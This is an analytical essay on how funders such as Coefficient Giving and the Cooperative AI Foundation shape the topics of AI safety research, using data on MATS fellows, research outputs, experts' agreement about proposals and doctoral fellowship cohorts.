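Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is "the biggest funder in the space by far", according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, a private foundation. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists 2025 gifts from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures totaling about $20 million. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $450,000. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists a single grant of $3.4 million for two earlier cohorts.

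Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff. It also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Counting funders would therefore overstate how many independent judgements determine where the money goes. The same would have been true in behavioural economics, where Eric Wanner shaped the programmes of both foundations.

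The funder also has its own MATS stream. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes the fellows as junior grantmakers on a team that made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. They help to investigate applicants, shape the team's strategy and write sections of future calls for proposals. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building*, which describes a track for people who want to start organisations, lists Coefficient Giving's 2025 call among the track's sources of project ideas. A funder can thus pay for a fellowship that trains people to write the calls that later fellows answer. Fellows might bring in ideas the staff would not have had, but the staff choose the fellows, and they look for clear thinkers who preferably know the field already, through published papers or earlier mentorship programmes.

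A shortage of staff may narrow a funder's choices as much as its preferences do. Coefficient Giving, which is short of staff rather than money, closed one of its open calls so that its grantmakers could concentrate on finding and developing projects themselves, although its staff said they would rather do both. Open calls bring in ideas the funder hasn't thought of. The Rockefeller Foundation lost some of that openness during the Depression, when a shortage of money led it to drop small, scattered grants.

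### Counting topics

Four recent counts allow an effective number of topics:

| What was counted | Number | Effective number of topics | Topics on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellows, winter 2025 | 77 | 4.4 | 5 |
| MATS posters, winter 2026 | 54 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Technical AI safety staff, 2025 | 604 | 5.3 | 17 |
| Research outputs in technical AI safety, 2025 | 772 | 4.5 | 7 |

The rows use different lists, so their figures can't be ranked against one another. The posters come from the closing event that MATS (2026) describes. In the staff figure, each organisation falls under one heading, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. The largest heading is "miscellaneous", with 190 people, followed by interpretability with 122, evaluations with 100 and language-model safety with 82.

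The outputs come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue of papers and posts that Coefficient Giving pays for. Three of its seven sections hold 79% of the outputs: black-box safety with 222, interpretability with 202 and evaluations with 183. The effective number of topics is 4.5 if each section counts as a topic and about 42 if each of the review's 74 agendas does, so the field can look narrow or broad depending on how topics are counted.

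The catalogue also leaves out governance and policy. Its compilers tried to include early-stage work that is hard to write up, but say they mostly failed. A reader from the company AE Studio pointed out that the three papers listed for it had invented titles but correct links. Such errors would have to be common to change the shares much, but the shares for agendas with only three or four outputs are less certain.

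MATS closely resembles the field around it. If we leave out its governance fellows and match its tracks to the review's sections, the shares are nearly the same:

| MATS track, winter 2025 | Share of technical fellows | Nearest sections of the review | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 35% | Black-box safety, and using AI to solve alignment | 32% |
| Interpretability | 26% | Interpretability | 26% |
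| Evaluations | 25% | Evaluations | 24% |
| Agency | 14% | Theory and multi-agent work | 16% |

The matching is a judgement call, and a different matching would move the figures by several points. Even so, it is hard to argue from these data that MATS was pulling the field towards a favourite topic, and it did little to change the mix of topics. When a programme reproduces the current mix in a growing field, the large areas stay large.

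MATS says it deliberately cut interpretability's share of fellows for winter 2025, when it was 23%, but the change seems not to have lasted. A year later, interpretability accounted for 17 of the 54 posters (31%), more than any other category. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts fellows and the other counts posters, and the organisers used the category loosely, including some posters about reading a model's written reasoning. Still, rebalancing one cohort may not keep the next one balanced.

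### Four explanations for the crowding

Open Philanthropy, the main donor to MATS, seems to have had a much clearer influence on the size of the field than on its mix of topics. It recorded $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarking, according to an analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. Evaluations had 22% of the fellows in the following winter's MATS cohort, far less than if MATS had simply followed its main donor. MATS did raise the share of evaluations and cut interpretability that winter, which is consistent with wanting to please the donor. Its advisers included people from grantmaking organisations, so their ratings are hard to separate from the funder's taste.

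A shortage of mentors is the weakest explanation. In winter 2025, mentors asked for almost three times as many fellows as MATS could take. That summer, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 supervised 98 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Small areas also had unused mentors: nine of the 15 mentor applicants in agency and nine of the 15 in governance did not get places. MATS may have judged them to be weaker mentors, but a different panel could have chosen differently. The mentor pool does limit the range of options, because only people already in the field apply to supervise.

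Employers probably matter more. MATS tells applicants to the megastream that its fellows often get long-term jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Anthropic hires more than a third of its own fellows. People who want such jobs have good reason to learn the kind of work those organisations do, and three-quarters of MATS's applicants selected the empirical track before MATS assessed them. They may also have been responding to what MATS offered. A survey asking applicants which track they would choose if all led to equally good jobs would help separate these motives.

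Current models also make some topics easy to study. Nanda tells applicants to his stream that he works out which problems matter before artificial general intelligence arrives, then picks those that researchers can make progress on with today's models. Fellowships of 10 weeks to five months, with a paper or poster due at the end, favour the same problems. The topic "emergent misalignment" came from a surprising experimental result in a paper co-written by Daniel Tan, a MATS fellow, and within a year the Shallow review listed 17 outputs on it. Mentor-based selection had helped to open a topic that nobody had planned, much as Delbrück's fellowship led to work on phages, but researchers could still study it quickly on existing models.

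Jobs and feasibility therefore fit the evidence better than a shortage of mentors does, and they explain why the fellowships and the wider field look so alike. Funders are still partly responsible, because somebody chose to make the fellowships last 12 weeks and end with a poster. A programme that paid people for three years would have made other topics feasible.

### How far experts agree about proposals

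If experts could tell which safety projects were best, crowding into a few areas would be less of a worry. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, an Anthropic fellow, and Joren and Benton, two of the company's researchers, tested whether experts can do this. A language model inferred the question behind each of 93 proposals that mentors and others had presented in Anthropic's programme, then wrote new proposals to answer it. Four experienced safety researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

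Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair, so two people who had talked each other round couldn't inflate the result. They estimated how often another expert would prefer the same proposal:

| Judgements included | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Only those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
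| The 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, whose scores also differed by at least two points | 77% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% |

Before discussion, experts agreed only slightly more often than chance. Even when one expert was confident and had scored two proposals far apart, another ranked them in the opposite order almost a quarter of the time. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others were about how well a technique would work.

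The proposals were all empirical and all came from one language model, so they may have been more alike than real applications. A fellowship panel would probably agree more easily about which applicants are clearly weak, but it may also have to compare interpretability with governance, which is harder than comparing two experiments. The best language model matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time. MATS used models for a different task, scoring people's skills and experience, but the result is a reason not to let models choose between research plans.

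This disagreement could still narrow the field if judges divide into groups that favour different techniques. If three of five judges trust one technique and two trust another, the first will win every majority vote. Baig and colleagues found that experts disagree about techniques, so this is a practical concern. A programme could check for such a split by recording each judge's research area beside their scores.

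### Concentrating when time is short, or spreading

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says it has shortened its investigations and wants to "bet big from the start" where its conviction is high. Its largest AI safety grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research. At the $40,800 that Kidd quotes for each extra MATS fellow, the same money would pay for about 3,900 fellows. A grant this large concentrates money and judgement in one organisation, but it may still broaden the research agenda if Resolution works on questions that shorter programmes avoid.

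The argument about time comes from Nanda's approach. Research that produces results after powerful AI arrives may be too late to help. In the earlier example of ten researchers, moving three of them to the weaker method raised the group's chance of success from 60% to 65%. Suppose the weaker method needs ten years, and the group has only a 30% chance of getting that long. The weaker method's chance of helping drops from 20% to 6%, and splitting the group gives 1 − 0.44 × 0.94, or about 59%, which is slightly worse than the 60% from keeping everyone together. Splitting is better only if the chance of having ten years is above about 45%. Two people who agree about every research method can therefore still disagree about how to divide the fellows, because they expect powerful AI at different times.

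The case for spreading fellows across topics rests on doubt about which approach will work. MATS acted on this doubt when it accepted lower-rated mentors for the sake of diversity. The ten-researcher example assumes that the two methods succeed or fail independently, but the popular areas may share a weakness. Proponents of what the Shallow review calls "high-actuation spaces" argue that interpretability and much other alignment work assume today's kind of computing and will not transfer if later AI systems run on something different. If interpretability, control and evaluations all depend on future systems resembling current language models, one wrong guess could undermine most of the field's work at once, and a funder would gain less from spreading fellows among those three areas than the effective number suggests.

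Some critics even think a crowded area does harm. One reader of the Shallow review wrote that control research, which aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems that might be misaligned, was raising the risk of catastrophe by making early warnings less likely. Most people in the field disagree, since 22 of the year's outputs were on control. But if experts disagree about whether an area helps or hurts, a funder has reason to keep some fellows outside it.

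Funders with shorter timelines still have reason to spread their fellows across different approaches, but the kinds of spread worth funding change. A funder who expects powerful AI within three years could divide its fellows among several quick methods that would fail for different reasons, and it might bring in people from security, economics or biology who already have the skills. A theory programme that needs a decade would be harder to justify, unless the funder thought AI systems might soon speed up the theory.

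### Letting one person say yes

Regranting gives more weight to individual judgement than an ordinary panel does, because the funder gives someone a budget to spend without a committee's approval. Manifund, an online platform through which several donors supported MATS in 2024, has run a regranting scheme for AI safety. Regrantors can move quickly and back people they know, and a rejected applicant can try another regrantor with different tastes.

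The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grant rounds since 2019 with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It asks several "recommenders" to state how valuable each additional sum would be to each applicant, and software combines their answers into a suggested allocation. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them mildly like. This resembles the Villum Foundation's golden tickets, except that recommenders can express degrees of enthusiasm.

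A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of five judges, deciding independently, has a 10% chance of liking an unusual project and a 70% chance of liking a mainstream one:

| Rule | Unusual project passes | Mainstream project passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least three judges must like it | 0.9% | 84% |
| One judge is enough | 41% | 99.8% |

The mainstream project is almost 100 times as likely to pass under majority rule, but only about two and a half times as likely when one judge is enough. The fund would still have to choose among the projects that passed, because money is limited. The looser rule also lets through more bad projects, including some that four judges were right to reject, which is a serious drawback where a project could do harm as well as fail.

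As with golden tickets, the gain depends on the judges having different tastes. Regrantors and recommenders for AI safety tend to come from the same small community as its mentors, and Tallinn has his own priorities. The fund supports organisations more than individual fellows, so it affects the agenda mostly by helping programmes such as MATS exist. MATS could apply the idea directly by letting each of its 12 advisers choose one mentor alone. Those 12 places would be almost a third of a cohort of 38 mentors, and one adviser working on agent foundations would have as much say over them as each of the six working on control.

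## Cooperative AI and its main dedicated funder

Cooperative AI is a smaller subject than alignment and has its own charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation has published biographies of two cohorts of doctoral fellows, descriptions of most of its grants, and lists of what it won't pay for. Outsiders can use these to compare the people it chose with its definition of the subject.

### Naming a subject that already existed

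*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the name for AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Much of this research already existed. Computer scientists had simulated groups of interacting agents since the 1970s, and others worked on game theory, voting or translation software. The paper called the new field a bet that these researchers would have more productive conversations if they shared a problem, a theory and a vocabulary.

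They distinguished the field from alignment, which concerns a "vertical" relationship in which a person's wishes take priority over a machine's. Cooperative AI takes everybody's preferences as given and studies "horizontal" relationships between parties whose interests all count. An AI assistant that misunderstands which meetings its owner wants has an alignment problem. When two faithful assistants can't agree on a time because each hides how flexible its owner is, that is a problem for cooperative AI.

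Dafoe and colleagues also argued that AI researchers had neglected such problems. Using keywords as a rough guide, they found that 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, where one side gains only if the other loses, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and nearly all of them leave some room for cooperation. Researchers may have preferred chess and two-player poker because such games are easier to solve. If so, feasibility was shaping the agenda before the field had a funder, much as today's models make some alignment topics easier to study than others.

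Dafoe and colleagues also warned in the paper that, without a technically precise scope, the name "cooperative AI" could become an "amorphous cloud of meaning" that covered everything people call trustworthy or beneficial AI.

### The foundation and its money

Dafoe and five co-authors announced the Cooperative AI Foundation in a *Nature* commentary in May 2021. It started with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit that later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures. According to the page *Macroscopic Ventures* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the funder wants to reduce existential risks from conflict, among other things. It gave away about $30 million in 2025 and was an early investor in Anthropic.

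Weaver had coined "molecular biology" for work he was already funding, whereas researchers named cooperative AI before funding followed. The researchers and funders soon overlapped, though. By late 2025, five of the eight people who wrote the 2020 paper were trustees or advisers of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and another trustee, Jesse Clifton, was a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic.

The same money also helped build the laboratories that would train fellows. In 2021 Polaris committed $3 million to a new cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave that laboratory another $500,000 and gave £166,370 to help Jakob Foerster set up a group at Oxford. Conitzer and Foerster both advise the foundation. Under its rules, advisers can apply for grants but outside reviewers assess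 their applications, and staff and trustees can't receive grants.

### From cooperative skills to the risks of many agents

At first the foundation mainly wanted to improve what it called the cooperative intelligence of AI systems. It recognised that the same skills can also do harm, since an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. So it favoured "differential progress", meaning research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or coercion.

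For its 2025 grants, the funder listed eight research areas and accepted only proposals that matched at least one. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice for the university's researchers, names the two high-priority areas, which were measuring whether AI systems can cooperate and measuring whether they tend to. The others included collusion, security, and AI that helps people cooperate. Applicants could suggest a new area for a later call.

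In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a long report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. The report sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to do so. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in ways people don't want, such as pricing programs keeping prices high. The report also lists seven risk factors, including private information and small changes spreading through a network. Seven of the 44 authors had received grants from the foundation, and three were in its first cohort of fellows.

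In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues discussed collusion as a possible drawback of research on cooperation. By 2025, it was one of three main kinds of failure. The emphasis had moved from building systems that can cooperate towards preventing harm from systems that interact.

This shift went further in June 2026, when the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency, in a funding call worth up to $10 million. Google's charity, Google.org, also supported it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* names four priorities: realistic testbeds, the science of agent networks, the protocols agents use to identify and trust one another, and oversight of large groups of agents.

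The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists what the partners would not fund. Some items follow from the original definition, such as the alignment of a single AI system. Others cut into it:

| Subject | In the 2020 paper | In the 2026 joint call |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools that help people cooperate | Part of the field, with language translation as an example | Excluded |
| General cooperative skills of AI agents | A central goal | Excluded without a clear safety motive |
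| Simple games from game theory | Used to explain the main ideas | Excluded without a credible route to realistic agents |
| Conceptual or policy work | Expertise from law, politics and economics expected to help | Excluded if purely non-technical |

The partners say they left some topics out because others are pursuing them through different channels. Their preference for testbeds also resembles the argument that a young field needs a shared instrument before it can make progress. The simple games may have served their purpose by 2026, when researchers could study language-model agents directly. Still, the exclusions greatly change what a researcher in this field can get paid to do.

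### What the fellowship offers and asks

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first fellowship, for 2025, offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, minus whatever the student already received, and paid tuition where necessary. The foundation would renew the award each year, for up to three years, as long as the fellow kept working on cooperative AI. Fellows could depart from their original proposals, so this condition was a mild form of steering.

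For 2026, most fellows receive budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing, and invitations and contacts, but no living stipend. Only the "Scholars", whom the foundation ranked in the top 1% of applicants (which would be two or three of the 240), can get living costs of up to $40,000 a year for up to three years.

This makes the fellowship less able to bring new people into the field. A student with no other funding could have lived on the 2025 award. In 2026, most fellows first need funding from a university, a supervisor or another funder, so those other sources largely determine who can take part. The foundation spends less on each fellow and loses less if it chooses badly, but it probably also adds fewer researchers who would otherwise have done something else.

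The foundation selects fellows on three criteria: the potential impact of the proposed research, academic excellence, and commitment to problems of cooperation among many agents. Academic excellence concerns the person, while the other two mostly concern fit with the programme. Fellows find their own doctoral supervisors, so selection is not mentor-based, although some supervisors already held grants from the foundation.

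### Two cohorts as data

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* contain a biography of each fellow:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 177 | 240 |
| Fellows | 16 | 14 |
| Share of applicants accepted | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Fellows who share a supervisor with another fellow | 6 | 2 |
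| Fellows whose supervisor has held a foundation grant | 6 | 3 |
| Fellows who have been at MATS | 3 | 3 |
| Fellows in computer science, AI or machine learning | 16 | 11 |

In 2025, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Conitzer each supervised two fellows, and Philip Torr and Christian Schroeder de Witt at Oxford supervised another two between them. In 2026, Foerster supervised two fellows and no one else supervised more than one. One of the 2025 fellows also worked for the Cooperative AI Foundation as a research engineer. The foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* records that it had already paid for another to attend MATS.

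These ties don't prove favouritism. The foundation gave early grants to some of the best-known people in a small subject, and their students were likely to apply and to have relevant experience. But the Swedish studies found a bonus for connected applicants, so favouritism is worth checking for. Only the foundation could do this, because it holds the rejected applications.

The cohorts come from a narrow range of disciplines. Where a biography names no department but describes computer science work, the table counts the fellow under computer science. The effective number of disciplines was 1.0 in 2025. In 2026 it was 14² ÷ 124, or 1.6, because one fellow each came from statistics, cognitive science and information studies. No biography places a fellow in a department of economics, politics or law, although Dafoe and colleagues had hoped to learn from all three fields. Counting first degrees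 would show more variety, since some of the 2025 fellows had studied neuroscience, economics or philosophy.

Sorting by topic takes more judgement. Here is one way to do it, using the same four headings for both years:

| Main topic of the biography | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How AI agents cooperate, negotiate or reason about one another | 9 | 6 |
| AI that supports people's decisions, including group deliberation | 1 | 5 |
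| Harm from groups of agents, such as collusion | 2 | 3 |
| Safety of a single AI system and its users | 4 | 0 |
| Effective number of topics | 2.5 | 2.8 |

For 2026, the squares of the counts add up to 70, and 14² ÷ 70 is 2.8. Picking 14 people at random from three equally common topics would give about 2.7 on average. The 2026 cohort is therefore about as broad as random selection would produce within those three topics, all of which fit the foundation's definition.

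The result depends heavily on the headings. If we merge them into two, AI agents and people's decisions, the effective number for 2026 falls to 1.8. If we split them into 12 narrow topics, such as decision theory, covert collusion and social norms, it rises to 10.9. The result also depends on where we put borderline cases. One fellow asks what AI systems should align to when people's values differ and change, and another designs statistical tools for decisions under uncertainty. If we moved both to the heading for single AI systems, the 2026 figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.4. That increase is twice the difference between the two cohorts, so we can't tell from these data whether the fellowship broadened or narrowed.

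Biographies are also an imperfect guide to projects. The 2026 announcement mentions a fellow who will build a simulated research team with decoy agents that try to expose collusion, but none of the 14 biographies describes this work. The same caution applies to the four 2025 fellows who wrote mainly about single AI systems. The foundation says it will generally not consider work on aligning one AI with one person, so either these fellows' proposals fit its definition better than their biographies did, or the panel interpreted the definition loosely.

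The clearest change is the growth in work on people's decisions, from one of 16 fellows to five of 14, though this could be due to chance. But four months after the foundation welcomed fellows who study how AI can help groups deliberate, it took part in the joint call, which excludes most such research.

### Who else pays

Many fellows already depend on other sources of funding. Universities and supervisors support doctoral students, and one 2026 fellow holds a US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship. Companies pay for some of the research directly, and seven of the eight people who wrote the 2020 paper worked at DeepMind. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, gives about $5 million a year for AI safety and lists multi-agent scenarios as one of its four categories. In *Coordination and accountability*, the institute asks for ways to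 align powerful AI without relying on one central authority, which is a somewhat different idea of the subject.

The foundation's own grants are small compared with these sums. The 17 it had described by July 2025 total about $3.7 million. They had begun to reach other disciplines. The first 12 all went to university research groups, mostly in computing, but two of the next five went to peace researchers in Sweden.

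The $10 million joint call is nearly three times as large as those 17 grants combined. One of the 17, worth $213,707 or about 6% of their total, pays for AI tools to help humanitarian negotiators. If the partners spend the full $10 million and none of it goes to such tools, that share drops to under 2% of the combined money. New money given under a narrower definition can therefore shrink other work's share of the agenda even while every existing project continues.

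As in alignment, counting funders overstates the number of independent views. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, three papers inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation. Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. The five organisations share one list of exclusions, so an applicant whose work is excluded loses all five potential funders at once. Separate calls might each have excluded different work. In the call's guidance, the foundation also cites examples of the work it wants, including papers by a 2025 fellow and a 2026 fellow. The foundation's research director co-wrote one of them.

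### Holding the subject together or fixing it early

The first argument for a single definition is that the subject was scattered. A game theorist, a designer of deliberation software and an engineer testing language models shared no journal, department or conference, and might never have met without a workshop and a funder that called them all cooperative AI researchers. A published definition also tells applicants what to expect, unlike an unwritten preference. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* requires reviewers to ask how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without the grant. Few funders write that question into their rules, and it should discourage grants on topics that companies or other funders already support.

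The worry is that the people who define the subject also choose, train and cite the people who enter it. Definitions written this early rest on guesses. The joint call is a bet that the main danger will come from large networks of agents deployed by different owners. If AI systems that mediate between people turn out to cause more trouble, for example by manipulating a negotiation, the field may have few researchers trained to deal with it.

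So far, the evidence supports the defence of the fellowship better than the worry about it. Its topics are spread about as widely as its definition allows, students bring their own supervisors, and the 2026 cohort had fewer connections to the foundation's grantees than the 2025 one. The definition has also changed, since the foundation's priorities shifted noticeably between 2021 and 2026. The joint call is more concerning because it has more money and more exclusions, and there are fewer alternatives to it.

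Even so, the joint call funds projects of one or two years, and the foundation supports other programmes. On Manifund, AI Safety South Africa describes a separate research fellowship in Cape Town, for which the foundation provides research direction and mentors. Its topics include AI that helps people cooperate, and funders can back fellows with other interests through a "wildcard track". More than 1,000 people applied. The next doctoral fellowship is also open for applications until 20 December 2026. The topics of those applicants, and of the 226 whom the foundation turned down for 2026, would show whether its panel narrows the subject or applicants have already narrowed it themselves.
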